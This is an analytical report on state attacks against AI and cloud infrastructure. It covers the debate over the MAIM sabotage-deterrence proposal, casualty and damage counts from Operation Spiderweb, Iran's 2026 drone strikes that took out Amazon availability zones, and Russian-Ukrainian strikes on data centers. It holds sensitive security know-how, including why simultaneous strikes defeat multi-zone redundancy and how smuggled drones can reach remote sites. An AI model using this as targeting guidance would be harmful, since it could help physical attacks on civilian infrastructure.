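Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI project. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence, and attack, when the chips were only for a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a new kind of model, and the United States would do nothing until it was too late. Because missing a real threat could be fatal, a frightened government would lean toward attacking, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first.

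He also doubts that governments are watching the right things. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but progress can come from better algorithms, which counting hardware does not reveal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

Mistakes are especially serious in physical attacks. A spy who investigates the wrong company does little harm, and a government can sometimes call off a mistaken cyberattack. But it can't undo a strike on a building, and if the site also served ordinary customers, the strike would harm them too.

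Abecassis argues that the proposed remedy is circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but can't tell when the threat applies without inspections. To avoid this problem, they would have to threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI, which he regards as close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer is that any race to superintelligence suffers from poor visibility, so MAIM is not to blame for it. They argue that governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them with or without MAIM, which at least gives them a reason to accept inspections. They say that if a rival refuses transparency and fortifies its data centers, that is evidence of hostile intent.

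Whether this works depends on whether states would sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. Several critics complain that the original paper blurred the distinction between predicting such sabotage and recommending that states prepare to carry it out. If states are going to do it regardless, rules and inspections can only help, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right. But if most governments would otherwise tolerate a rival's AI project, as they have so far, a doctrine of striking first adds a new danger. Bad information is much more dangerous when a government has promised to act on it. The evidence so far favors the critics. The attacks on data centers in 2026 took place in wars already under way, and none is known to have been an attempt to stop a bid for superintelligence.

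If a refusal counts as evidence, a state could react to it without knowing what was inside the building, which partly answers Abecassis. But companies have always kept their work secret from competitors, and since 2026 they have also had an ordinary reason to protect their buildings.

### Retaliation and escalation

A state that bombs a rival's data center has to expect the rival to hit back. Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation could deter the attack. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be worse, and China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

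The RAND authors fear instead that a government would carry out the threat. Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and may misread them. They also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. These objections are in tension, since one implies that the threat is too weak to be believed and the other that it is too dangerous to accept. Both could still be true at different times, because a government might dismiss the threat for years and then panic.

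Abecassis explains how MAIM could expand beyond threats to AI projects. It begins as deterrence by denial, because the threat is only that the AI project will fail. If sabotage merely delayed the project, which he thinks likely, the threat would be too weak to stop a state that believed its survival was at stake. The state making the threat would then have to add punishment by endangering things unrelated to AI, a step already included at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder.

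Hendrycks and Khoja give several answers, some stronger than others. One is that MAIM, unlike MAD, doesn't depend on retaliation. That is true of the state that carries out the sabotage, because it isn't responding to an attack. But the answer doesn't address retaliation by the state whose data center was sabotaged, which also worries Wildeford and Delaney.

RAND objects that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". The proposal's defenders reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this view eventually, as happened with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Other governments may do so, but after an attack the opinion of the country attacked matters most, and Americans are unlikely to accept the loss of a $39 billion campus as fair.

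The comparison with Iran has a similar weakness. The United States could use force against Iran's nuclear program because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran was attacking Amazon's data centers in the Gulf by March 2026.

The best defense of the proposal is that sabotage would escalate in steps. A state that began with small acts would show that it was serious and give both governments time to negotiate. Delaney also finds this plausible. The argument is weaker for the later steps, when a state goes from interfering with computers to blowing up buildings in another country. Cheap drones might make that jump a little smaller, because they do less damage than missiles and may be easier to disown.

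Wildeford and Delaney also object that attacks on AI projects could be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attribution doesn't matter, because a state will fear losing its project no matter who might sabotage it. They are right about the fear of loss, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim may not know whom to negotiate with, or even that the damage was deliberate.

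Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, he would back it up by spreading out and protecting data centers and by keeping the means to retaliate. He argues that this is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when both sides knew they would not gain by striking first. His plan also has a gap, because it relies on superintelligence arriving gradually. If one country made a sudden leap, a promise not to interfere would benefit that country.

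Delaney is one of the few participants to put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works roughly as predicted. These are one person's guesses, and Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent. The chance of a physical strike must be lower than his 60 percent for sabotage, because cyberattacks alone could cause the delay. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

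## Operation Spiderweb against Russian bombers, June 2025

In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that took off inside Russia, close to their targets. They didn't have to fly all the way from Ukraine, as the drones it uses against refineries do.

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the country's domestic security agency, prepared the operation for about 18 months. It smuggled FPV drones and explosives into Russia, and trucks carried 117 drones to places near five air bases, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) by the defense intelligence company Janes. The bases were spread across Russia. Dyagilevo is about 470 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, and Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers away, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

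Only two of the five attacks clearly destroyed aircraft. Satellite images show the remains of seven bombers at Belaya, according to TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025), and Janes counts five destroyed aircraft at Olenya, in the Arctic. At Ivanovo, drones targeted two A-50 radar planes, but these may have been out of service, since at least one lacked engines. Images of Dyagilevo showed no obvious damage. The explosives meant for Ukrainka, in the Far East, blew up on the way there. Janes calls only the Ukrainka attack unsuccessful, but those on Ivanovo and Dyagilevo also seem to have achieved little.

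### Counting the aircraft

The SBU claimed responsibility and said it had hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025). CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025) reports that Russia called Ukraine's estimates exaggerated and admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases. American officials thought Ukraine had hit about half as many aircraft as it claimed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).

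Outside analysts made their own counts from satellite images and video the drones sent back. They include Janes, TWZ, and the analysts cited in Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

| Count | Destroyed | Hit or damaged | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBU | No figure | 41 hit | Its own statement |
| US officials, in bne IntelliNews | 10 to 11 | About 20 hit, including those destroyed | Not disclosed |
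| TWZ | 10 to 11 bombers | No figure | Mainly satellite images |
| Janes | 12 | 2 more damaged, 8 more possibly damaged | Drone video matched with satellite images from before and after |
| Militarnyi | 13 | No figure | Satellite images |
| The Insider | 15 | Up to 23 affected | Satellite images for the first figure, drone video for the second |

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing aircraft hit with aircraft destroyed. Ukraine's SBU said 41 aircraft were hit, while an official of the country's National Security and Defense Council said at least 13 were destroyed. Some later accounts don't make this distinction. CSIS, for example, writes that Ukraine "targeted and destroyed" more than 40.

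The two kinds of evidence also have opposite weaknesses. Video from a drone can show it landing on an aircraft but not what happens next, and TWZ points out that some of the warheads may have failed to explode. A satellite image shows a burned-out wreck clearly but can miss shrapnel holes that would keep an aircraft on the ground. Clouds hid the bases at first, so the earliest images came from radar satellites, which work through cloud but show less detail. Russian crews meanwhile cleared away wreckage and moved other aircraft. They had also put tires on the bombers' wings to confuse incoming weapons, and some observers mistook these for scorch marks.

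Janes probably has the best count, because it checked the videos against images of the same aircraft. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* gives the same likely losses: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. Adding all the aircraft that Janes lists as damaged or possibly damaged brings the total to 22, close to the American estimate of 20 hit. Ukraine therefore probably destroyed about a dozen aircraft and hit about 20 in total, far fewer than the 41 it claimed to have hit.

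Estimates of the share of the fleet vary for similar reasons. The SBU said it had hit 34 percent of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main airfields. Trench Art's *Russia's Surviving Bombers Are Evacuating* puts the 11 wrecked bombers at about 14 percent of the active fleet, while The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) estimates the loss at about 20 percent of combat-ready long-range bombers. The last two figures could both be right, because not every active bomber is ready for combat.

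The monetary estimates differ even more. Russian investigators put the damage at 2 billion rubles, or $23.7 million, according to The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026). Ukraine's figure is nearly 300 times as high. Divided among 12 aircraft, the Russian figure is about $2 million each, far too little for a strategic bomber. But any price is somewhat artificial, because factories stopped making both types of bomber decades ago and Russia can't buy replacements. The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, according to CSIS, so all 117 cost $117,000 at most, not counting the 18 months of work to prepare the attack.

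### Human pilots and AI

The evidence points to human pilots flying the drones with some help from software. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* goes well beyond that evidence by describing all 117 drones as "AI-powered".

Janes concludes from footage of the controls that pilots operated the drones remotely, possibly from Ukraine, and probably steered them by hand on the final approach. Zelensky also emphasized the role of individual pilots.

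The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route and set off their warheads automatically when they reached their designated targets. TWZ could not confirm this, although it considers the technology feasible. CSIS thinks image recognition probably helped the pilots, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike.

Even if the SBU's account is accurate, people had chosen the targets beforehand. Under the US Defense Department's definitions, a drone that finishes such an attack by itself is semi-autonomous. Nothing published so far shows a drone selecting a bomber without human direction.

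Autonomy could still matter in an attack on a data center. Zelensky said that every drone had its own pilot, so a larger attack of the same kind would need more trained people. Software that took over more of the flying would remove that limit, and hitting a building would be easier to automate than hitting one particular aircraft in a row.

### Why distance gave no protection

Russia had treated distance as a defense. According to CSIS, it had moved many Tu-95MS bombers from other bases to Olenya, whose Arctic location had seemed to put it out of Ukraine's reach. Distance helps against a drone launched from Ukraine, which has to carry enough fuel for the trip and may spend hours in airspace where Russian forces can detect it, but not against one launched nearby, which leaves defenders very little time to react. Brady Africk, an analyst of satellite images, told Reuters that Belaya also had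 several flat decoy aircraft, which had apparently failed to mislead the Ukrainians.

To overcome the distance, Ukraine had to accept other difficulties, the first of which was preparation time. Ukraine can attack a refinery again within days, but Spiderweb took a year and a half to prepare and lasted one day.

Ukraine also needed people and goods inside Russia. Its own personnel left before the attack, according to CSIS. The operation also relied on Russian truck drivers who apparently did not know what they were carrying. Four of them spent more than a year in custody on terrorism charges. The Insider reports that a Moscow court released them in September 2026 after prosecutors found the evidence too weak for a trial. The drivers say they called the police and tried to shoot down the drones.

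It is hard to say whether another country could find this kind of help in the United States. Ukrainians often speak fluent Russian, and many have family in Russia, so Ukrainian agents can live there without attracting much attention. Chinese agents might stand out more in rural Indiana. But the United States receives far more foreign goods and visitors than Russia does in wartime, and it has less reason to be suspicious of them.

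Secrecy was essential too. Ukraine did not even tell the United States, and one leak in those 18 months could have ended the operation. Finally, the bombers were parked in the open, some with cruise missiles already under their wings. Solid hangars would probably have saved many of them. Even with these advantages, Ukraine destroyed aircraft at only two of the five bases.

### Russia's retaliation and the bombers' retreat

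President Vladimir Putin told President Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond. That prospect was more alarming than usual because the bombers are one of the three parts of Russia's nuclear arsenal, along with land-based missiles and submarines. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking such forces raises the risk "because you don't know what the other side's going to do." Starchak (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a risk of uncertainty about how Russia's nuclear forces would develop at a time when arms control was not working.

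Within a week Russia carried out heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukraine, but it had been doing so for years, so it's difficult to tell how much of this was retaliation. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, even though the operation had attacked its nuclear bombers. This is slight evidence that sabotage of an AI project would not end in nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Russia, and two nuclear powers at peace might behave differently.

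Russia protected its bombers mostly by moving them farther away. By June 11 it had sent dozens of them to more remote bases, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia reportedly redeploys bombers to Far East bases after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*. Three months later, The Insider found that missile attacks by bombers had become much more expensive and more complicated to organize.

By November 2026 Russia had concentrated its bombers, although TWZ had expected the attack to make it spread them out more. Analysts of satellite images found 47 strategic bombers, nearly the whole fleet, at Ukrainka, probably parked in the open, according to ifeng's *俄军将10架图-160、37架图-95MS集中部署远东乌克兰卡基地* (2026). Ukraine had tried and failed to hit this Far Eastern base in 2025. The same article reports that even before Spiderweb, Russia was planning up to 20 hardened shelters at Engels, one of its main bomber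 bases. In October 2026 they were still bare frames. By keeping the bombers at Ukrainka, Russia accepts a flight of nearly 5,400 kilometers each way when it uses them against Ukraine.

The move makes attacks on Ukraine harder but does not prevent them. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said in November that the bombers could return to European Russia within half a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*. Spiderweb did Russia lasting harm, including the permanent loss of the aircraft it destroyed, but it did not end the bombing.

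### Attempts to repeat the attack

Israel used a similar method soon afterward, when it attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. According to Israeli officials, the attack used drones that Israeli agents had placed inside Iran beforehand. The drones supported a large air campaign, so they did not have to do all the damage.

Ukraine may have tried again in 2026. In July the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said it had foiled attacks on Ukrainka and on Shagol, a base in the Chelyabinsk region, and arrested the people involved, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Claims It Foiled Ukrainian Attacks on Military Air Bases* (2026). A few days earlier it had reported a similar plot in the Rostov region. Xinhua's *蛛网”行动翻版？* (2026) relays the FSB's statements that it had watched the operation at every stage and seized 24 drones. In October the FSB reported stopping another drone attack, on an air base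 in Voronezh, according to *FSB Shuts Down Ukrainian Drone Plot Targeting Voronezh Military Airfield* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

The FSB has an interest in announcing such successes, especially after missing the original operation. Its reports, if true, suggest that the method is much harder to use against a country that is looking for it. If they are false, Ukraine may not have tried again. Ukraine has no publicly confirmed second success on the scale of Spiderweb.

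Ukraine has continued to attack parked aircraft. In January 2026 the SBU said its drones had struck at least 15 aircraft on Russian airfields during 2025, according to Newdick's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 41 unless it leaves out Spiderweb. International Business Times' *Ukraine Says It Hit Five Russian Warplanes Deep Inside Russia* (2026) reports that in November Ukraine said it had damaged five warplanes at the Savasleyka airfield, including three of a type that carries hypersonic missiles. Ukraine's long-range drones can now reach much of Russia from Ukrainian territory, so it has less need to smuggle small ones across the border.

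### Parked bombers and data centers

Several writers have applied the lesson to data centers. According to War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy website, similar attacks on them are easy to imagine. Bisnow, which covers commercial property, mentions the smuggled drones in discussing a possible attack from within the United States. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), a report from the think tank FPRI, calls American data centers "perilously exposed".

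A data center would be easier to reach than a Russian bomber. Bombers fly from base to base, so Ukraine could have prepared for 18 months and then found the parking areas empty, a risk that someone attacking a data center would not face. Air bases also have soldiers and often air defenses, while data centers have mostly relied on fences, guards and cameras. A remote location would not help much, as the strike on Olenya showed. Developers plan to put 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, but they are going there for cheap energy, not safety.

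The comparison is much weaker for damage. A bomber has a thin skin and carries tons of fuel, so a small explosion can start a fire that destroys the whole aircraft. A data center's equipment is spread over many rooms and often several buildings. Ukraine used 117 drones, nearly ten for every aircraft it destroyed, and the same number would probably leave most of an AI campus standing.

FPV drones might still interrupt a data center's work. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage from Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf as moderate but the disruption as extensive. But Iran used much larger drones, so its strikes don't prove that FPV drones could do the same.

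A data center is also easier to replace than a Tu-95MS, at least for an owner that can buy the chips. Russia will never replace the 11 bombers it lost, but a data center's customers may not have to wait for it to be rebuilt. In the Gulf, the services that kept running were those with work spread across several sites, according to The Strategist's *Cloud to ground*. A large training run would be harder to move than a banking app, but a developer with a recent saved copy of its model could continue elsewhere once it found enough chips.

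Damage to a data center would also be harder to assess than damage at an air base. The bombers were in plain view, and analysts still disagree over whether Ukraine destroyed 10 aircraft or 15.

Launching drones from inside a rival's country is especially awkward for MAIM because it takes so long to prepare. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years to pass between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. If it took only months, a state that began an 18-month operation when its rival fully automated AI research would be too late. It would have to hide the drones in the rival's country while the two were at peace and the rival had done nothing to provoke an attack. If the rival found them, it might reasonably conclude that an attack was coming, which could start the crisis that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

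Secrecy and deterrence also conflict, because a government that learns of hidden drones will search for them. The state making the threat could keep it vague and rely on its rival remembering the attack on the Russian bombers. That might make the rival more cautious, but it would also give the rival good reason to inspect more cargo and protect its data centers. An attacker that had used all its hidden drones on one campus could not quickly strike again when the owner started repairs.

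## Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, March 2026

Iran's long-range drones can reach data centers in the Gulf from Iranian territory, so Iran did not have to smuggle drones across a border. It hit the first data centers on the second day of a war.

American and Israeli forces began a major assault on Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against neighboring countries that host American bases, attacking airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities as well as the bases, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Before sunrise on March 1, Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain the same morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes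 Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank, describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

Amazon took nearly 36 hours after its first report of trouble to mention drones, according to The Stack, a technology news site. It first reported that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its UAE data centers, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. On the afternoon of March 2, US Pacific time, it wrote that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a strike "in close proximity" had damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon declined to answer questions outside its status page, which described the damage only in general terms.

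### Damage and lost services

Amazon reported damage to the buildings and their power supply and, in some cases, further damage from the water used to suppress fires. The Record reported that debris started the fires, and that local fire departments shut off both the power and the generators while putting them out. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* reports that cooling systems also failed. Some of the harm therefore came from fighting the fires rather than from the explosions, and water can ruin electronics beyond the reach of a small warhead.

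The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's services, including rented servers, file storage and databases. People in the region had trouble with banking, payment, ride-hailing and delivery apps, in some cases for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Snowflake, which sells data analysis software that runs on Amazon's cloud, warned that its customers in the UAE region might be unable to sign in or run queries. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its operations overnight to Amazon data centers in other regions, so its outage was short even though the damaged buildings stayed out of use.

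### Two availability zones at once

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network links, so a fire or blackout in one should not affect the others. Customers who spread their work over several zones can keep their services running when one fails.

Moving traffic to other zones worked fairly well in Bahrain at first, because the strike cut power to only one zone. By the next morning some services had done this and were recovering, according to the Amazon updates in IsDown's *Increased connectivity issues and API error rates* (2026). Customers whose servers and disks were in the zone without power had to wait or restore from backups.

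In the UAE, drones hit two of the region's three zones. The design assumes that two zones will almost never fail together, which is true only if their failures have separate causes. If, hypothetically, each zone failed independently on one day in a thousand, two particular zones would fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years, and few customers would pay to prepare for that. But an attacker can hit two zones in one morning. Putting the zones in different buildings doesn't help much, because they have to be close enough to exchange data quickly, which leaves all of them within reach of the same drones.

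Losing a second zone is much worse than losing the first. Many cloud databases keep a copy of the data in each of three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. Such a database can keep accepting changes after losing one zone but not after losing two, even if the third is undamaged. The third zone is also unlikely to have enough idle servers for all the customers who want to move there. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, likewise attributes the failure of the usual backup arrangements to simultaneous physical damage at several sites.

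In April, a second availability zone failed in Bahrain, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline as well. Amazon later said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

### Amazon's lengthening estimates

On March 2, Amazon expected that restoring power and connections in Bahrain would take at least a day (Pingoru's log, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). A few hours later, it warned that recovery in both the UAE and Bahrain would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). By April 30, it expected recovery to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). That week, Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted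 and had stopped billing customers there (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*).

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes two September 15 updates in which Amazon acknowledged that some data was permanently lost. Amazon could not restore any data that customers had stored only in one particular zone in the UAE or only in the Bahrain region. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or copies they could still reach.

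Amazon was still working on the other two zones in the UAE. StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* reproduces the statement, in which Amazon counted both as affected, although drones had reportedly struck only two of the three zones in March. Amazon said it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would give an update in the coming months. The next update for customers in Bahrain was due in early 2027.

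Neither region had fully recovered after more than six months, while a Russian refinery often restarts within weeks of a strike. The first drones probably did less damage than this delay suggests, because the war was not over, Iran had attacked Bahrain again, and Amazon had little reason to install new servers where another drone might destroy them. It's not clear how much of the delay came from the damage and how much from the danger of rebuilding.

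### Why Iran struck

Iran's Fars News Agency, which announced that the Bahrain strike was deliberate, said Iran had wanted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence work, Kahn reports. It was reasonable to suspect such a role, because the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud. Several news organizations reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on that cloud, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the attack on Iran. Claude was part of a system that helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

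Nobody has shown that any of this work ran in the buildings Iran hit, and neither Amazon nor the US military has disclosed whether the strikes affected military computing. In their RUSI commentary, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings hosted military work. They suggest that Iran wanted to scare investors away from Gulf states that had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and to make ordinary people feel the war when their payments failed. Both motives fit a campaign that also hit airports and hotels, and would make sense even if the buildings held no military data.

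RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the data centers in the UAE, since its other strikes in the Gulf were fairly precise and a data center is a large target. Iran's intended target in Bahrain is less certain. Fars claimed credit for that strike in particular, but it was the one that missed the building. Iran may have aimed badly, or it may have attacked something else nearby and claimed credit afterward.

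An attacker that doesn't know who uses a data center also has a legal problem. The laws of war protect purely civilian data centers, and allow an attack on one that also does military work only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which site, and they can move work between sites, so an attacker can rarely weigh the two properly. A government that wanted to stop a training run on a campus that also serves ordinary customers would have the same difficulty.

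### Later strikes and threats

After the March strikes, Iran publicly named American technology companies as targets. Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, listed roughly 30 locations in the Middle East as "enemy technology infrastructure", according to Euronews (2026). Many of them, such as Palantir's offices and an Nvidia engineering center in Tel Aviv, were not data centers. Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) reports that on March 31 the Guards named 18 companies, accused them of helping to plan and monitor American strikes, and said attacks would begin the next day.

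At about the same time, the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data center in Bahrain in response to assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not confirm that anything had been destroyed. There were also reports of a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai, which the Dubai government denied, according to Ekantipur's *Iran targets major tech companies in West Asia* (2026).

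In July the Guards twice more said they had destroyed an Amazon data center in Bahrain. They made the first of these claims on July 22, after American strikes on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). They made the second two days later, calling the target an "intelligence data centre", NDTV reported. The three claims may refer to different buildings, but they are poor evidence of how much damage the Guards did. Still, they don't seem to be entirely invented, since European satellite images showed damage at two sites in Bahrain, one of which hosts Amazon equipment, according to ICT Business.

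Whatever Iran hit in July, Amazon's customers apparently did not notice, because Amazon had moved them elsewhere long before, as Morales points out in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The July strikes may still have discouraged Amazon from rebuilding.

The threats had little visible deterrent effect. The Guards had threatened to punish technology companies if assassinations continued, and the United States was still bombing Iran in July. This is weak evidence about deterrence, however, because damage to data centers was a small part of the war's total cost. Iran was already under attack and faced no obvious additional consequences for hitting Amazon.

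Iran renewed its threats in October 2026, when talks to end the war were going badly. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would target "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites" in the region if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Later that month, officials described detailed plans to attack undersea internet cables in the Gulf, and Iran said it could target seven major cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Damage to those cables could slow cloud services even if the data centers were undamaged.

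Al-Monitor's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026) interprets the warnings as an attempt to turn Iran's exposure to another round of attacks into leverage. The warnings could also provoke the war they are meant to prevent. The threat to data centers is credible because Iran has already struck some. But Iran is threatening AI facilities to deter an attack on itself, whereas under MAIM a state would threaten them because of what they were about to produce. Iran would have the same reason to threaten them if the Gulf's AI projects were making no progress.

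### Effects on AI development

No AI developer has reported losing a frontier training run in the strikes. Amazon listed only general cloud services as disrupted, and the companies that complained were banks, delivery firms and other ordinary users. Amazon hasn't published a full list of customers in the damaged buildings, so somebody may have been training a smaller model there. But the three largest known AI data centers are in the United States, far outside the range of a drone launched from Iran.

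The March strikes hit Amazon's existing cloud sites, while the Gulf's biggest AI campuses were mostly still plans. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together intend to build 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Nvidia and others, on a campus meant to reach five gigawatts. Iran has explicitly threatened the project, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

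The military's use of Claude is the closest link between the strikes and frontier AI, and it involved running an already trained model. If the strikes had interrupted that work, Amazon could probably have moved it to another region, as Careem moved its app. Anthropic would still have had the model and would have continued its research as before.

Careem needed only ordinary servers, which Amazon has in large numbers around the world. A developer that lost a campus during a training run would need about as many specialized chips as it had lost, and other companies or projects would probably be using them. If recovery took as long as Amazon's, the developer could be without the damaged buildings for six months or more.

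The permanent data loss also matters to AI developers. A company that wants to protect a valuable model from spies has a reason to keep few copies, because each additional copy increases the risk of theft. If it kept them all in one region, a strike could erase the model along with the chips. A second copy in another country would prevent that, but spies could steal that copy too.

The strikes are weaker evidence about what drones could do to a whole AI campus. Iran's direct hits disabled two data centers, even though Gulf air defenses, by Soliman's figures, stopped about 95 percent of its drones through early May. If two strikes closed two of New Carlisle's 18 buildings and the damage did not spread, Amazon would lose about a ninth of the campus, which would slow a training run but might not stop it.

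Iran's strikes may have done more to delay planned AI data centers than to harm existing ones. By September the UAE was reportedly revising its plans for Stargate, and insurance in the Gulf had become more expensive. Soliman was probably too confident when he argued in May that Iran had failed to frighten investors, citing Brookfield Asset Management's decision to go ahead with a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar.

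## Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centers, autumn 2026

Six months after Iran's strikes hit an American company's property in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine began attacking data centers in each other's territory. Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). In October, Ukraine hit five Russian data centers in 11 days, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Three belonged to the internet company Yandex, which trains its AI models on supercomputers that were in the damaged sites.

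| Date | Attacker | Target | Weapon | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Russia | Kyiv sites used by the internet providers Utels and Pavutyna | Drones | The providers and Ukraine's digital ministry |
| September 24 | Russia | Kyiv site housing the web host MiroHost | Unclear | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| September 25 and 26 | Russia | Datagroup and Cosmonova, Kyiv | Unclear | The companies |
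| October 6 | Russia | Four named Ukrainian data centers | Unclear | Russian Defense Ministry |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Drones | Yandex and Zelensky |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Drones | Yandex and the drones' maker |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Drones | Yandex |
| October 11 | Russia | Unnamed Ukrainian data centers | Unclear | Russian Defense Ministry |
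| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Drones | ABC News |
| October 18 | Ukraine | Site serving VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Drones | ABC News |
| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Ballistic missile | Datagroup |

### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Russia had attacked Ukrainian telecommunications sites before, and a strike in July damaged one of Kyiv's main data centers, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*. On September 23, drones damaged several sites in the city. According to Ukraine's digital ministry, about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble getting online. One strike apparently hit an exchange where providers pass traffic to one another, so customers in Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region, far from the capital, also had outages. The attacks on Kyiv that day killed two people and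 injured at least 43.

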